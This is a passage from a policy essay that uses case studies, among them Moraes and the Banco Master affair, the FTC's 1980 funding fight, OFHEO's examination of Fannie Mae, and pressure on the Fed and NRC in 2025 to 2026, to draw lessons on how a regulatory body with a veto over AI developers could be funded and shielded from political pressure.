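In 2026 a police investigation of fraud at Banco Master, a collapsed bank, reached Moraes. Police found that his wife had provided legal services to the bank under a contract worth 130 million reais ($25 million). On 1 September Justice André Mendonça, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, unsealed part of the police file, including dozens of messages in which the bank's owner, Daniel Vorcaro, appeared to seek Moraes's advice (ABC News' *Brazilian Supreme Court justices at odds* (2026)).

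On 14 September Moraes denied wrongdoing in a 44-page reply, summarized in *A defesa de Alexandre de Moraes antes da sessão no STF* (Gallas, 2026). He argued that police had found no message written by him, and that 47 of 52 notes on Vorcaro's phone matched nothing in the banker's WhatsApp conversations. He called the affair revenge by allies of those convicted over the coup attempt. He also said that Mendonça could not lawfully investigate a fellow justice without the full court's permission. Mendonça was open to criticism too, because he had met Vorcaro privately in 2025 and later questioned him in jail with no police or prosecutors present.

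By then Moraes had already used the fake news inquiry to accuse Mendonça of persecuting him. He was turning an investigation he controlled against a colleague who was looking into his conduct, which was close to the abuse that critics had feared. Chief Justice Edson Fachin had responded by taking over the inquiry, although he had written the lead opinion upholding it in 2020.

On 9 November Fachin closed the inquiry after prosecutors told him it had served its purpose (Maia, 2026, *Edson Fachin arquiva inquérito das fake news*). He found that Moraes had repeatedly extended it and widened its subject without adequately explaining why, and that it had produced 104 further proceedings. *Fim do inquérito das fake news não anula atos de Moraes* (Ramalho, 2026), a report in a newspaper critical of Moraes, adds that some of these had barely progressed in years. Fachin ordered a case-by-case review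 and an eventual end to the secrecy. But he did not annul Moraes's acts, and he defended the original reasons for the inquiry.

Moraes can no longer use the inquiry to open new investigations in the name of protecting the court. He kept the criminal cases already under way, and in mid-November he still led about 97 percent of the court's undecided criminal actions, according to *Moraes Still Runs Most Brazil Criminal Cases* (Fonseca, 2026). On 16 November he refused to let two senators and a party leader visit Bolsonaro (Petrov, 2026, *Supreme Court Judge Blocks Bolsonaro Visits*).

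The court has yet to decide whether to investigate Moraes. It took up the question on 15 September, but a justice's request for more time suspended the session for up to 90 days, past the October elections (Correio do Povo's *Como o STF empurrou o futuro de apurações sobre Banco Master* (2026)). The justices had split into two evenly balanced groups, with one seat vacant after nominee Jorge Messias was rejected, according to Terra's *Caso Master escancara racha no STF, expõe jogo de forças* (2026). The Senate has dozens of requests to impeach Moraes. The protection that kept the US from removing him would also make it hard for Brazilians to remove him if the accusations proved true.

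Moraes's veto over X was durable, since X obeyed and he went on deciding cases. But because he alone held so much power, a scandal about his wife's contract could cast doubt on unrelated rulings. He also probably didn't need so many roles to act quickly, since the panel reviewed his order within three days. An AI veto body could let one member issue an emergency stop order if the other members had to confirm it within days, without that member's vote. Someone else should investigate whether the developer had broken the rules.

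## Two US regulators whose budgets were attacked: the FTC in 1980 and the overseer of Fannie Mae in 2004

US regulators are usually more exposed to budget pressure than Brazil's Supreme Court, whose budget neither Musk nor the US government could influence. Congress decides each year how much most US regulators can spend, and the companies they regulate can lobby Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, tried to restrict television advertising to children. In 1980 its money ran out and it closed for a day. Congress also took away part of its power over such advertising. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) investigated the accounts of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. In 2004 the company's lobbyists tried to get Congress to withhold $10 million from OFHEO until it had a new director. OFHEO finished the investigation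 anyway, and Fannie Mae paid a $400 million penalty.

### The plan to restrict children's advertising

American children in the late 1970s saw at least 20,000 television commercials a year, about 7,000 of them for sugary products, according to Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. Tracy Westen ran the FTC's project to restrict them. Three advocacy groups and the head of the Food and Drug Administration had urged the FTC to act. In April 1978 it proposed a rule with three parts:

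- No advertising at all on programmes with many viewers too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. The FTC at first took this to mean children under eight.
- No advertising of the foods most likely to rot teeth on programmes with many viewers aged eight to 11.
- Health messages, paid for by the advertisers, to balance commercials for other sugary foods that these older children saw.

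The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had spent 14 years on the staff of the Senate committee that oversaw the agency, and he thought the plan was politically safe. In *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture on the fight, Pertschuk (1981) recalled reasoning that few politicians would side with junk food advertisers against children.

He was proved wrong within weeks, when a Washington Post editorial on 1 March 1978, before the formal proposal, called the plan "a preposterous intervention" that would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". The Post usually supported an active FTC, so its opposition showed politicians that they could attack the plan at little risk. Pertschuk had presented the plan as a defence of the family, which was the FTC's best argument, but the Post presented it as government taking over from parents.

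### How the FTC united its opponents

The industries opposed to the plan raised $16 million, equal to a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. Westen believes the FTC provoked much of this opposition by putting every remedy into one proceeding, which "flushed out and organized every potential opponent". Makers of cereal, sugar, sweets and toys joined the broadcasters, as did farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Cigarette companies, which did not advertise to children, contributed because they expected to be next.

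The FTC was also in conflict with many other industries. A 1974 law let it write rules for whole industries, and by 1979 it had proceedings open on funeral homes, used cars and product standards. It was studying life insurance and suing Sunkist, a farmers' cooperative, for monopolization. A spokesman for the Chamber of Commerce joked that every business now belonged to a society of "Victims of the FTC".

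Industries with separate grievances against the FTC formed a coalition through bargaining in Congress. Each wanted an amendment that would stop the proceeding against it. According to Pertschuk, Senator Wendell Ford reasoned that putting all these amendments in one bill might win enough votes to override a presidential veto. Each new FTC proceeding therefore added votes to the same bill.

The FTC had done little to win over the people who controlled its money. Pertschuk took nearly a year to visit the members of the House subcommittee that set the agency's budget. By then the industry's chief lobbyist, Tom Boggs, had visited one of them, Joseph Early of Massachusetts. At a hearing in March 1979, Early demanded to know what the FTC had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, his home city, and walked out while Pertschuk was struggling to answer. FTC staff then searched three days of Worcester's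 newspaper and found 15 advertisements that showed benefits of the agency's work, such as ones for discounted Levi's jeans. A year later Early praised the FTC. But many House members had already promised their votes to the first business lobbyist who visited them, and Pertschuk said the FTC could not change their votes even when it changed their minds.

### A one-day shutdown and a narrower law

Congress funds an agency in two steps. An authorization law, which often lasts several years, sets out what the agency may do, and an appropriation provides the money each year. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, called the three-year authorization bill the FTC's "Achilles' heel". In late 1979 the appropriations committees threatened to withhold all the FTC's money until Congress passed an authorization bill, so the FTC needed the bill that its opponents were attaching their amendments to.

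Consumer groups, trade unions and organizations of the elderly campaigned for the FTC. Nearly a hundred newspapers published editorials criticizing Congress, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed senators championing one industry after another. President Jimmy Carter promised to veto any bill that would "cripple the FTC". On 24 April 1980 he told the congressional negotiators what he would accept, and the senators backed down.

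The agency ran out of money about a week later anyway. GAO's *Funding Gaps Jeopardize Federal Government Operations* (1981) explained that federal agencies had until then cut travel and new contracts during funding gaps but kept working, because they assumed that Congress did not want them to close. On 25 April, Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti declared that agencies must stop work when their appropriations expire. The FTC was the first to close under his opinion, according to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025).

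The shutdown was only partly Congress's reaction to the children's advertising plan, although *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) presents it that way. Congress let the FTC's funding lapse during a fight over the agency's powers, but if the lapse had come a week before Civiletti's opinion, the FTC would probably have stayed open.

The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 did more lasting harm. It barred the agency from basing a children's advertising rule on "unfairness", in that proceeding or any similar one, though the FTC could still act against deceptive advertising. Mnookin and Foote (1980) had criticized the plan for relying mainly on unfairness, a standard with few precedents, although Westen says the case for protecting the youngest children rested on deception. The law also let the two houses of Congress together cancel any new FTC rule, a power the Supreme Court struck down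 in 1983.

Senator Robert Packwood, a Republican who had opposed the restrictions, predicted "a generation of kids with rotten teeth and cancerous lungs".

### Did the FTC retreat or discover that its plan was unworkable?

In March 1981 the FTC's staff recommended dropping the children's advertising rule, and the commission dropped it in October. The staff had concluded that children aged six and under cannot understand what a commercial is for, but had found no workable remedy.

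The proposal had real practical problems. Very young children made up about half the audience of only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. To cover Saturday morning cartoons, the FTC would have had to ban advertising wherever these children made up about 19 percent of viewers, including on programmes watched mostly by older children and adults. The staff could not easily define the foods that rot teeth, since potato chips turned out to be among the worst. They also lacked evidence that soft drink commercials changed children's long-term attitudes to nutrition.

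But the political position was also hopeless. President Ronald Reagan had taken office in January, and his choice to lead the FTC opposed the rule. A court had disqualified Pertschuk from voting on it, finding him biased because of a speech, and he stayed out of the case even after an appeals court cleared him. Westen takes the practical problems seriously but still says the FTC stopped "primarily for political reasons".

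Pertschuk noticed caution in the FTC's other work too. By late 1981 the agency had not asked permission to resume its insurance studies, had hesitated to propose stronger cigarette warnings, and had brought no new monopoly case against a farm cooperative. This looks like a strategic retreat, although new leaders who disagreed with the earlier policy might have done the same. Congress did not reauthorize the agency for more than a decade after the children's advertising proceeding ended.

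Beales, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau when he wrote, argues that lobbying alone cannot explain the backlash, because many people thought the plan went much too far. Another FTC rule supports his argument. The funeral rule required funeral homes to tell the truth and give customers an itemized price list. The House voted two to one to kill it in October 1979, but it survived the negotiations of 1980 and took effect in 1984. It came from the same agency and faced the same Congress, but it was easy to understand and had strong support among the elderly, who wrote to their representatives. The Chamber of Commerce did not help the funeral directors. Lobbyists fighting the children's advertising plan even opposed the amendment against the funeral rule, because they feared it would discredit the rest of the bill.

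### Fannie Mae's campaign against OFHEO

Fannie Mae is a private company with a public purpose. It buys some home loans from banks and guarantees others, which gives banks more money to lend. In June 2006 it held or guaranteed $2.4 trillion of mortgage assets, according to FHFA (2023), the agency that later replaced OFHEO.

Congress created OFHEO in 1992 to make sure that Fannie Mae and its competitor, Freddie Mac, operated safely. Fannie Mae lobbied successfully for provisions that weakened the new regulator and made its budget depend on annual appropriations. OFHEO collected its money from the two companies, but it could spend only what Congress approved. OFHEO's *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) includes a January 2000 memo in which a Fannie Mae lobbyist listed "keeping OFHEO in the appropriations process" among the company's aims. The memo is unusually direct evidence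 that a regulated company saw the annual budget as a way to control its regulator.

In July 2003, after an accounting scandal at Freddie Mac, OFHEO's director, Armando Falcon, announced an examination of Fannie Mae's accounts. The company's lawyers argued that OFHEO had no authority to rule on accounting. Its executives asked for help from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors.

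Fannie Mae's lobbyists also worked through the inspector general of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, who investigated misconduct in the department and had authority over OFHEO. The lobbyists had helped write a budget provision requiring OFHEO to spend at least 60 percent of its money on examinations and safety. Congress then asked the inspector general whether OFHEO had complied, and he found that it had.

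In April 2004 the inspector general received another request, this time to investigate whether OFHEO had leaked confidential information about Fannie Mae. OFHEO later found a nearly identical draft of the request letter on Fannie Mae's computers. Duane Duncan, the company's head of government relations, admitted under oath that Fannie Mae had initiated the request, and said its leaders hoped the result would discredit OFHEO's findings. The inspector general's report appeared on a congressional website for one hour, and in that time Fannie Mae copied it, then sent it to analysts and congressional staff.

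CFO's *Fannie Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006) named Senator Kit Bond, who chaired the subcommittee in charge of the housing department's budget, as the company's main ally. The lobbyists were also trying to add the provision withholding $10 million to a spending bill around the time OFHEO published its first findings in September 2004.

OFHEO was not a neutral judge of a campaign against itself, but its account relies largely on Fannie Mae's own emails and Duncan's testimony, so the main facts are hard to dispute.

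### The accounting findings and the penalty

OFHEO's *Report of Findings to Date* (2004) focused on how Fannie Mae had applied two accounting standards. One covers loans that a company buys for more or less than face value. The company must spread the difference over the loans' expected life. When interest rates fall and homeowners repay early, it may have to record a large expense at once.

This happened in 1998, when the extra expense was about $440 million. Senior executives would have lost their bonuses if Fannie Mae had recorded all of it. Fannie Mae recorded $240 million, put off the other $200 million and made further adjustments. It then reported earnings of $3.23 a share, exactly the figure that triggered the maximum bonuses.

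The other standard covers derivatives, the contracts Fannie Mae used to protect itself against changes in interest rates. The company treated many of them as perfect protection without doing the required tests, and so kept swings in their value out of its reported profits.

Ten days after publishing these findings, OFHEO reached an agreement with Fannie Mae's board that required the company to hold 30 percent more capital than the legal minimum. Fannie Mae still defended its accounting and asked the SEC's chief accountant to review it. On 15 December 2004, the chief accountant agreed with OFHEO on both standards and told the company to correct its accounts. The chief executive, Franklin Raines, and the chief financial officer, Timothy Howard, left soon afterwards.

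The final report, in May 2006, found much wider manipulation and estimated that Fannie Mae had overstated income and capital by $10.6 billion. More than $52 million of the $90 million that Raines received between 1998 and 2003 depended directly on earnings targets. Fannie Mae settled with OFHEO and the SEC for $400 million (OFHEO 2006) and agreed to limit the growth of its mortgage holdings.

Falcon had left by then, but his successors completed the examination. *OFHEO's Final Report on Fannie Mae* (2007), the House Committee on Financial Services' record of a June 2006 hearing, shows members of both parties praising OFHEO's work. The committee's chairman, Michael Oxley, said Fannie Mae had "sought to oversee OFHEO, instead of the other way around".

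### Why OFHEO held out

OFHEO had stronger evidence than the FTC. It had reviewed more than 200,000 documents and emails by September 2004, some of which openly discussed managing earnings. The FTC had to prove what small children understand and how commercials affect their later habits, which is much harder to document.

OFHEO was also investigating a narrower question, whether one company had followed two existing standards. The investigation did not threaten cereal makers, broadcasters or anyone else with a new rule. Fannie Mae had powerful allies, but few other companies had a reason to pay for its defence.

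The timing also helped Fannie Mae's overseer. The energy company Enron had collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and Congress had tightened the rules on corporate accounts in 2002. The FTC, by contrast, had faced high inflation and growing hostility to regulation in 1980.

The SEC's confirmation probably mattered most. OFHEO's evidence and its narrow question were already public in September 2004, but they did not stop the attacks. In late November, a New York Times headline reported that Congress was urging the ouster of two regulators. The SEC's decision came three weeks later, and Fannie Mae could not easily dismiss it because the company itself had chosen the SEC to judge the dispute. In April 2004, its lawyers had drafted a message for Raines to give the SEC, promising that Fannie Mae was "prepared to live with the consequences" of a review by accounting authorities. The Food and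 Drug Administration had also urged the FTC to act, but the advertisers had never agreed to accept the FDA's judgement.

A veto body could try to arrange something similar by agreeing in advance with an AI developer on an outside laboratory to repeat contested safety tests. The developer would then find it harder to call an unwelcome result biased.

OFHEO could correct Fannie Mae's accounts, but a bill to give it stronger powers over the company's capital and mortgage holdings was stuck in the Senate in 2006. In September 2008 the US government had to take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as their mortgage losses grew, and it eventually put well over $100 billion into them. A narrow question, such as whether a company's accounts are correct, is easier to defend but may leave out the greatest danger.

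### Annual budgets and fees

Congress can use an agency's budget to punish it precisely, which Whittington points out it cannot do to the Supreme Court. A spending bill can cut off a single investigation or, as Fannie Mae's lobbyists proposed, withhold money until a particular official leaves. Spending bills also come up every year, so an opponent who fails once can soon try again. And because the government needs these bills to pass, many legislators who have no quarrel with the agency may vote for one that punishes it.

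In 1981 GAO, Congress's audit office, proposed a permanent law allowing agencies to keep operating when their appropriations expire. This resembles the West African rule that keeps judges in office until their successors arrive. But GAO excluded programmes whose authorization had expired, so its proposal might not have helped the FTC, which was waiting for a new authorization.

In 2006 OFHEO hoped for a law that would give it "independence from the congressional appropriations process". Congress passed one in July 2008, when it replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). FHFA sets its own budget and collects it in fees from the companies it regulates. The companies had paid for OFHEO too, but Congress had decided each year how much it could spend. Fees do not protect an agency's head, however, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss FHFA's director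 at will.

Fee funding makes a regulator depend on the companies that pay the fees. This is most dangerous when those companies can choose a different regulator, because the agency loses income whenever it drives one away. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the banks it supervised and had a reputation for leniency.

Frontier AI has few large developers, so a regulator's income could depend heavily on each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a veto body needs $100 million a year and the largest developer pays $40 million of it. If that developer moved abroad, the others would have to pay two-thirds more to fill the gap, so they have a reason to want the body to treat their biggest competitor leniently.

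If developers pay the body a fee for each model it approves, it loses money whenever it refuses one. An annual fee based on computing power would avoid this, as long as developers owed it whether or not they released anything and could not withhold it during a dispute. A reserve covering a year's spending would give the body time to adjust if a large developer left.

Fees also make it harder for elected politicians to restrain a regulator that goes too far. If Beales is right that the FTC overreached in 1978, its dependence on Congress for money let legislators correct a mistake. Congress could still change the powers of a fee-funded regulator, but it would have to pass a law rather than let the money run out.

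## The Federal Reserve and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under pressure, 2025 to 2026

Independent funding does not stop a president from dismissing the people who run an agency. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that presidents could remove the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) at will, and Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump's appointee the same day. Trump went much further in his second term, dismissing members of commissions that Congress had meant to be independent.

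Trump's targets included Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC holds a safety veto, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without its licence. The Fed has no safety veto, but it can refuse presidents the cheaper borrowing they badly want. Both officials had fixed terms and similar legal protection. Hanson was fired in a single email in June 2025, but Cook was still voting on interest rates in October 2026, 14 months after Trump announced her dismissal.

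### How removal protection grew and shrank

The US Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but not how they dismiss them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It limited that power in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), ruling that President Roosevelt had unlawfully dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the FTC. The law allowed dismissal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had cited none of these causes. The Court reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress make rules and judged disputes, so it did not exercise the president's executive power. Many other commissions had similar protection or later received it.

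In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court ruled that the president could dismiss the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. It left two exceptions, one for expert commissions without much executive power and one for lower officials with limited duties. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the FHFA, which has narrower powers. Congress could then no longer protect the single head of a regulatory agency from dismissal at will, but members of commissions still seemed fairly safe.

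Trump soon tested that by dismissing dozens of commission members despite their legal protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On 22 May 2025, the Supreme Court let him keep two of them out of office while they sued, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025). In the same order, the justices signalled that the Fed was different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

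### What *Slaughter* allows

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional, and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it for him.

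The ruling directly covers only FTC commissioners, whom the president may now dismiss for any reason or none. Its reasoning applies much more widely, because an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies or suing them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The Court did not decide whether the same reasoning applies to special courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address officials whom agency heads appoint. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the history was much less clear than Roberts claimed, and predicted "chaos" for agencies and lower courts.

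A federal agency that ordered an AI developer to stop training a model would be carrying out a law against a private party, so Congress probably cannot protect the agency's members from removal. The Congressional Research Service lists some substitutes, such as requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that includes a vote from the opposition party. But a president can now dismiss the opposition's members, as Trump did at the FTC, so a supermajority rule helps only if it counts empty seats as votes against. These rules would also make stop orders harder to issue, unless Congress applied them only to approvals and to lifting a stop.

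### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Trump wanted the Fed to cut interest rates quickly. In July 2025 he wrote that they were at least three percentage points too high. The Fed's seven governors and five of its regional bank presidents vote on rates. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the US president can remove them only "for cause". No US president had tried to dismiss one in the Fed's 111-year history.

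On 20 August William Pulte, the FHFA's director, published a letter accusing Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Cook denies it. Since *Collins*, the president has been able to dismiss Pulte at will, but Cook was still protected from such dismissal. On 25 August Trump told Cook he had removed her. Filling her seat would probably have given him a majority of the seven governors.

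On 9 September, a judge ordered that Cook could stay in office while she sued. On 15 September, the day before a meeting on interest rates, an appeals court refused to suspend that order. The Supreme Court then put off a decision until it had heard arguments in January, in a one-paragraph entry in its *Order List* (2025), although it could have let the dismissal take effect immediately, as it had for Slaughter.

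The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day as *Slaughter*, this time by five votes to four. Under the ruling, the president can still dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, but only for cause, and courts can review whether there was cause. He must first explain the evidence, give the governor a way to answer, and set a deadline. An exchange of letters may be enough. A judge can also keep the governor in office during the lawsuit if the governor meets the usual conditions for a temporary order, which include being likely to win.

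The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations were sufficient cause. It set a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's work. Roberts explained that otherwise any misstep, past or present, "could provide a ready pretext for a Governor's removal", and governors would vote with that in mind. He treated this strategic retreat, caused by fear of dismissal, as a reason to read the law strictly.

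Roberts relied on history to explain why the Fed should keep a protection that the FTC had just lost. Congress created the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and presidents controlled neither. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), and Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. These objections are strong, but the exception stands, and no AI regulator could point to a predecessor from 1791. The history also shows a limit to the Fed's protection, because Andrew Jackson got rid of the Second Bank without dismissing its directors, by vetoing the extension of its charter in 1832.

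Roberts noted that nothing stopped Trump from "trying again" with proper notice. In August 2026 a White House aide wrote to Cook that Trump was considering removing her and gave her until the 26th to respond (Tucker and Wiseman, *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor*, 2026). In October Trump set up a committee of inquiry and ordered her to attend a hearing (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Its three members were his chief economic adviser and two other people he had chosen for government posts.

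On 17 November Cook refused to attend the hearing, by then postponed to December. Her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had warned that the committee could hold her absence against her. A hearing offers little protection when the accuser chooses the judges, so Cook's position now depends on what the courts accept as cause. The procedure has still kept her in office, with her vote, for more than a year.

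### The investigation of Jerome Powell

On Friday 9 January 2026, the Justice Department also served subpoenas on the Fed and threatened to prosecute its chairman, Jerome Powell, over his Senate testimony about a $2.5 billion renovation of the Fed's buildings. Powell made this public on Sunday evening in *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026). He said the real reason for the threat was that the Fed set rates to serve the public "rather than following the preferences of the President", as quoted in OPB's *DOJ subpoenas the Federal Reserve in an escalating pressure campaign* (2026). Within two days, Powell had given his supporters an explanation they could repeat, which OpenAI's directors never did.

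On 13 March Judge James Boasberg threw out the subpoenas. According to ABC News (2026), he found "essentially zero evidence" of a crime and concluded that the government wanted to pressure Powell into lowering rates or resigning. Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor in charge, promised to appeal.

Trump had meanwhile chosen Kevin Warsh to succeed Powell, whose term as chairman ended on 15 May. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, refused to support Warsh while the investigation continued. Republicans held 13 of the committee's 24 seats, so they needed Tillis to avoid a tie. After the ruling, Tillis said that appealing would only delay Warsh's confirmation, and he called the investigation "nothing more than a failed attack on Fed independence" (ABC 17 News). He had already decided to leave the Senate, so Trump could not threaten his re-election. Similarly, many of the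 Democrats who stopped Roosevelt's court-packing plan in 1937 did not face voters the next year.

Pirro closed the investigation on 24 April, which cleared the way for Warsh (Axios, *DOJ drops criminal probe into Fed chair Jerome Powell*, 2026). She said she might reopen it if the Fed's inspector general found wrongdoing (ABA Journal, *Justice Dept. drops criminal probe of Fed Chair Jerome Powell*). In early May the Justice Department also dropped its appeal, The Washington Post (2026) reported. Boasberg's ruling had blocked the subpoenas, but Tillis gave Trump a reason to stop fighting for them.

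### What the Fed did with interest rates

The Fed kept its main rate between 4.25 and 4.5 percent for the first eight months of 2025. It then cut the rate by a quarter of a point each in September, October and December, bringing it to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent. Trump had demanded much larger cuts, and the Fed justified these by pointing to a weaker job market. The pressure may still have had some effect.

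The Fed's 2026 decisions are better evidence of its independence. In September, with Warsh as chairman, it raised rates for the first time in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*). On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, it voted ten to two to keep them between 3.75 and 4 percent. The dissenters, Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack, wanted another increase (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). It was Cook's first dissent since she joined the board in 2022, and she cast it while facing the White House inquiry.

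Inflation had reached 3.7 percent, and one economist quoted by Gioino found the October decision hard to reconcile with the Fed's promise to restore stable prices. A nervous central bank might well wait until after an election to raise rates. Warsh said the committee wanted more data after the September increase, which is also a reasonable explanation. Either way, no committee member voted for the cut Trump wanted.

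### A licence as a veto

The NRC can stop a reactor by doing nothing, because federal law forbids anyone to run one without its licence. The applicant has to show that the design is safe. Most other veto bodies have to act to stop something, so an opponent can disable them by emptying their seats. Governments no longer had to fear the Southern African tribunal's rulings once it ran out of judges. Emptying the NRC's seats would instead delay applicants who need a commission vote, because the NRC cannot hold one with fewer than three commissioners.

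In January 2022 the NRC refused an application that the company Oklo had submitted in March 2020 to build a small reactor, called Aurora, in Idaho. The NRC's staff concluded that Oklo had not provided enough information about possible accidents or about which parts of the reactor mattered for safety. They did not conclude that the design was dangerous. Oklo could apply again, but it could not build Aurora in the meantime.

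Oklo's chairman was OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Chris Wright later joined its board before becoming Trump's energy secretary in 2025. However, there is no public evidence that the refusal led to Trump's changes to the NRC that year. Complaints about the regulator were much older and came from many other companies and both parties.

### New deadlines and the dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the life of existing ones within 12. To enforce the deadlines, the order called for caps on the licence fees that cover most of the NRC's budget. It also told the agency to cut staff and rewrite its rules.

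The deadlines do not force the NRC to approve anything, and it could refuse an incomplete application like Oklo's more quickly than before. But an agency with fewer experts and a fixed deadline may approve designs it hasn't fully understood, because it would have to defend a refusal in detail.

Another order that day directed the Energy Department to authorize test reactors itself, outside the NRC's licensing system. In August the department selected Oklo as one of the companies for this programme. The NRC kept its veto over commercial reactors, but some developers now had another way to start building.

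On 13 June the White House dismissed Hanson and gave no cause. Trump had first appointed Hanson, a Democrat, in 2020, and Biden had made him chairman. His term was due to run until 2029, and the NRC's founding law protects commissioners from dismissal in the same words as the FTC's. The Supreme Court had signalled three weeks earlier that this wording might not protect them, and since *Slaughter* it almost certainly doesn't. No particular licensing decision seems to have prompted the dismissal, so it is unclear whether it was retaliation or an assertion of control.

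Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned that summer, which left three of the five seats filled, the minimum for a vote. By September nearly 200 of the agency's roughly 2,800 employees had left since Trump took office. The Senate later confirmed two new commissioners, and one of them, Ho Nieh, became chairman in January 2026.

The NRC has approved several important projects since the order. It approved a larger version of NuScale's small reactor in May 2025 and the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan in July. In March 2026 it granted TerraPower a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, two years after the company applied. These approvals don't prove that standards fell. The NuScale approval came six days after the order, so the review was almost finished when the order was issued, and the NRC had already approved an unconventional test reactor in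 Tennessee in 2023. A better test will be whether the new commission refuses a weak application from a company with allies in the White House.

### Was the NRC too slow?

The case against the old NRC is strong. According to Trump's order, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for review. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. Delay can also harm people, because coal and gas plants keep polluting the air while regulators review a cleaner alternative.

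Incentives explain much of this. Everyone will blame the NRC if it approves a reactor that later has an accident, but hardly anyone outside the industry notices if it delays a safe one for five years. By 2024 few people in Washington were defending the agency's pace, and Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told it to work more efficiently. The Senate vote was 88 to two.

But slow licensing cannot explain the whole decline. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only two of them, years late and far over budget. Cheap gas and high construction costs stopped most of the others.

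An AI veto body would face the same complaint, and the complaint would sometimes be right. The body could publish how long each review takes and how much of that time it spends waiting for the developer. Otherwise, its opponents could blame it for delays it didn't cause.

### Turkey's central bank

Markets did not protect the Turkish central bank. When Turkey adopted a presidential system in 2018, decrees gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan direct power to appoint and dismiss the bank's governor. Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, whereas most economists think they reduce it.

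In July 2019 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the main interest rate at 24 percent. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut it to 8.25 percent within a year, as Erdoğan wanted. The lira fell to record lows, and Erdoğan dismissed Uysal too in November 2020.

Naci Ağbal then raised the rate to 19 percent, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. When markets opened on Monday, the lira lost as much as 15 percent of its value. Erdoğan did not change course, and under Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, the bank cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of the year. The lira lost about 44 percent against the dollar in 2021, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Erdoğan did not appoint officials who reversed the policy until after he won re-election in May 2023. By March 2024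 the rate was 50 percent.

Investors punished Erdoğan heavily, but neither parliament nor the courts stopped him. He also didn't accept that low rates were causing the damage. The threat of a market collapse deters leaders from attacking a central bank only if they believe the attack will cause the collapse.

### Why the Fed had defenders and the NRC had few

Trump had seen some of what an attack on the Fed might do. On 21 April 2025, after he had suggested for days that he might fire Powell, US shares fell by more than 2 percent and the dollar weakened. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Tariffs were also unsettling investors that month, so the threats to Powell probably explain only part of the fall. But an attack meant to lower borrowing costs can raise them, because lenders who expect more inflation demand higher interest on long-term loans.

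Markets hardly moved, however, when Trump announced Cook's dismissal or when Powell revealed the criminal investigation. Investors may have expected the courts and the Senate to protect the Fed. If so, markets do little to deter a president from attacking the Fed when investors trust its other defences. In both cases, judges and Tillis resisted more effectively than markets did.

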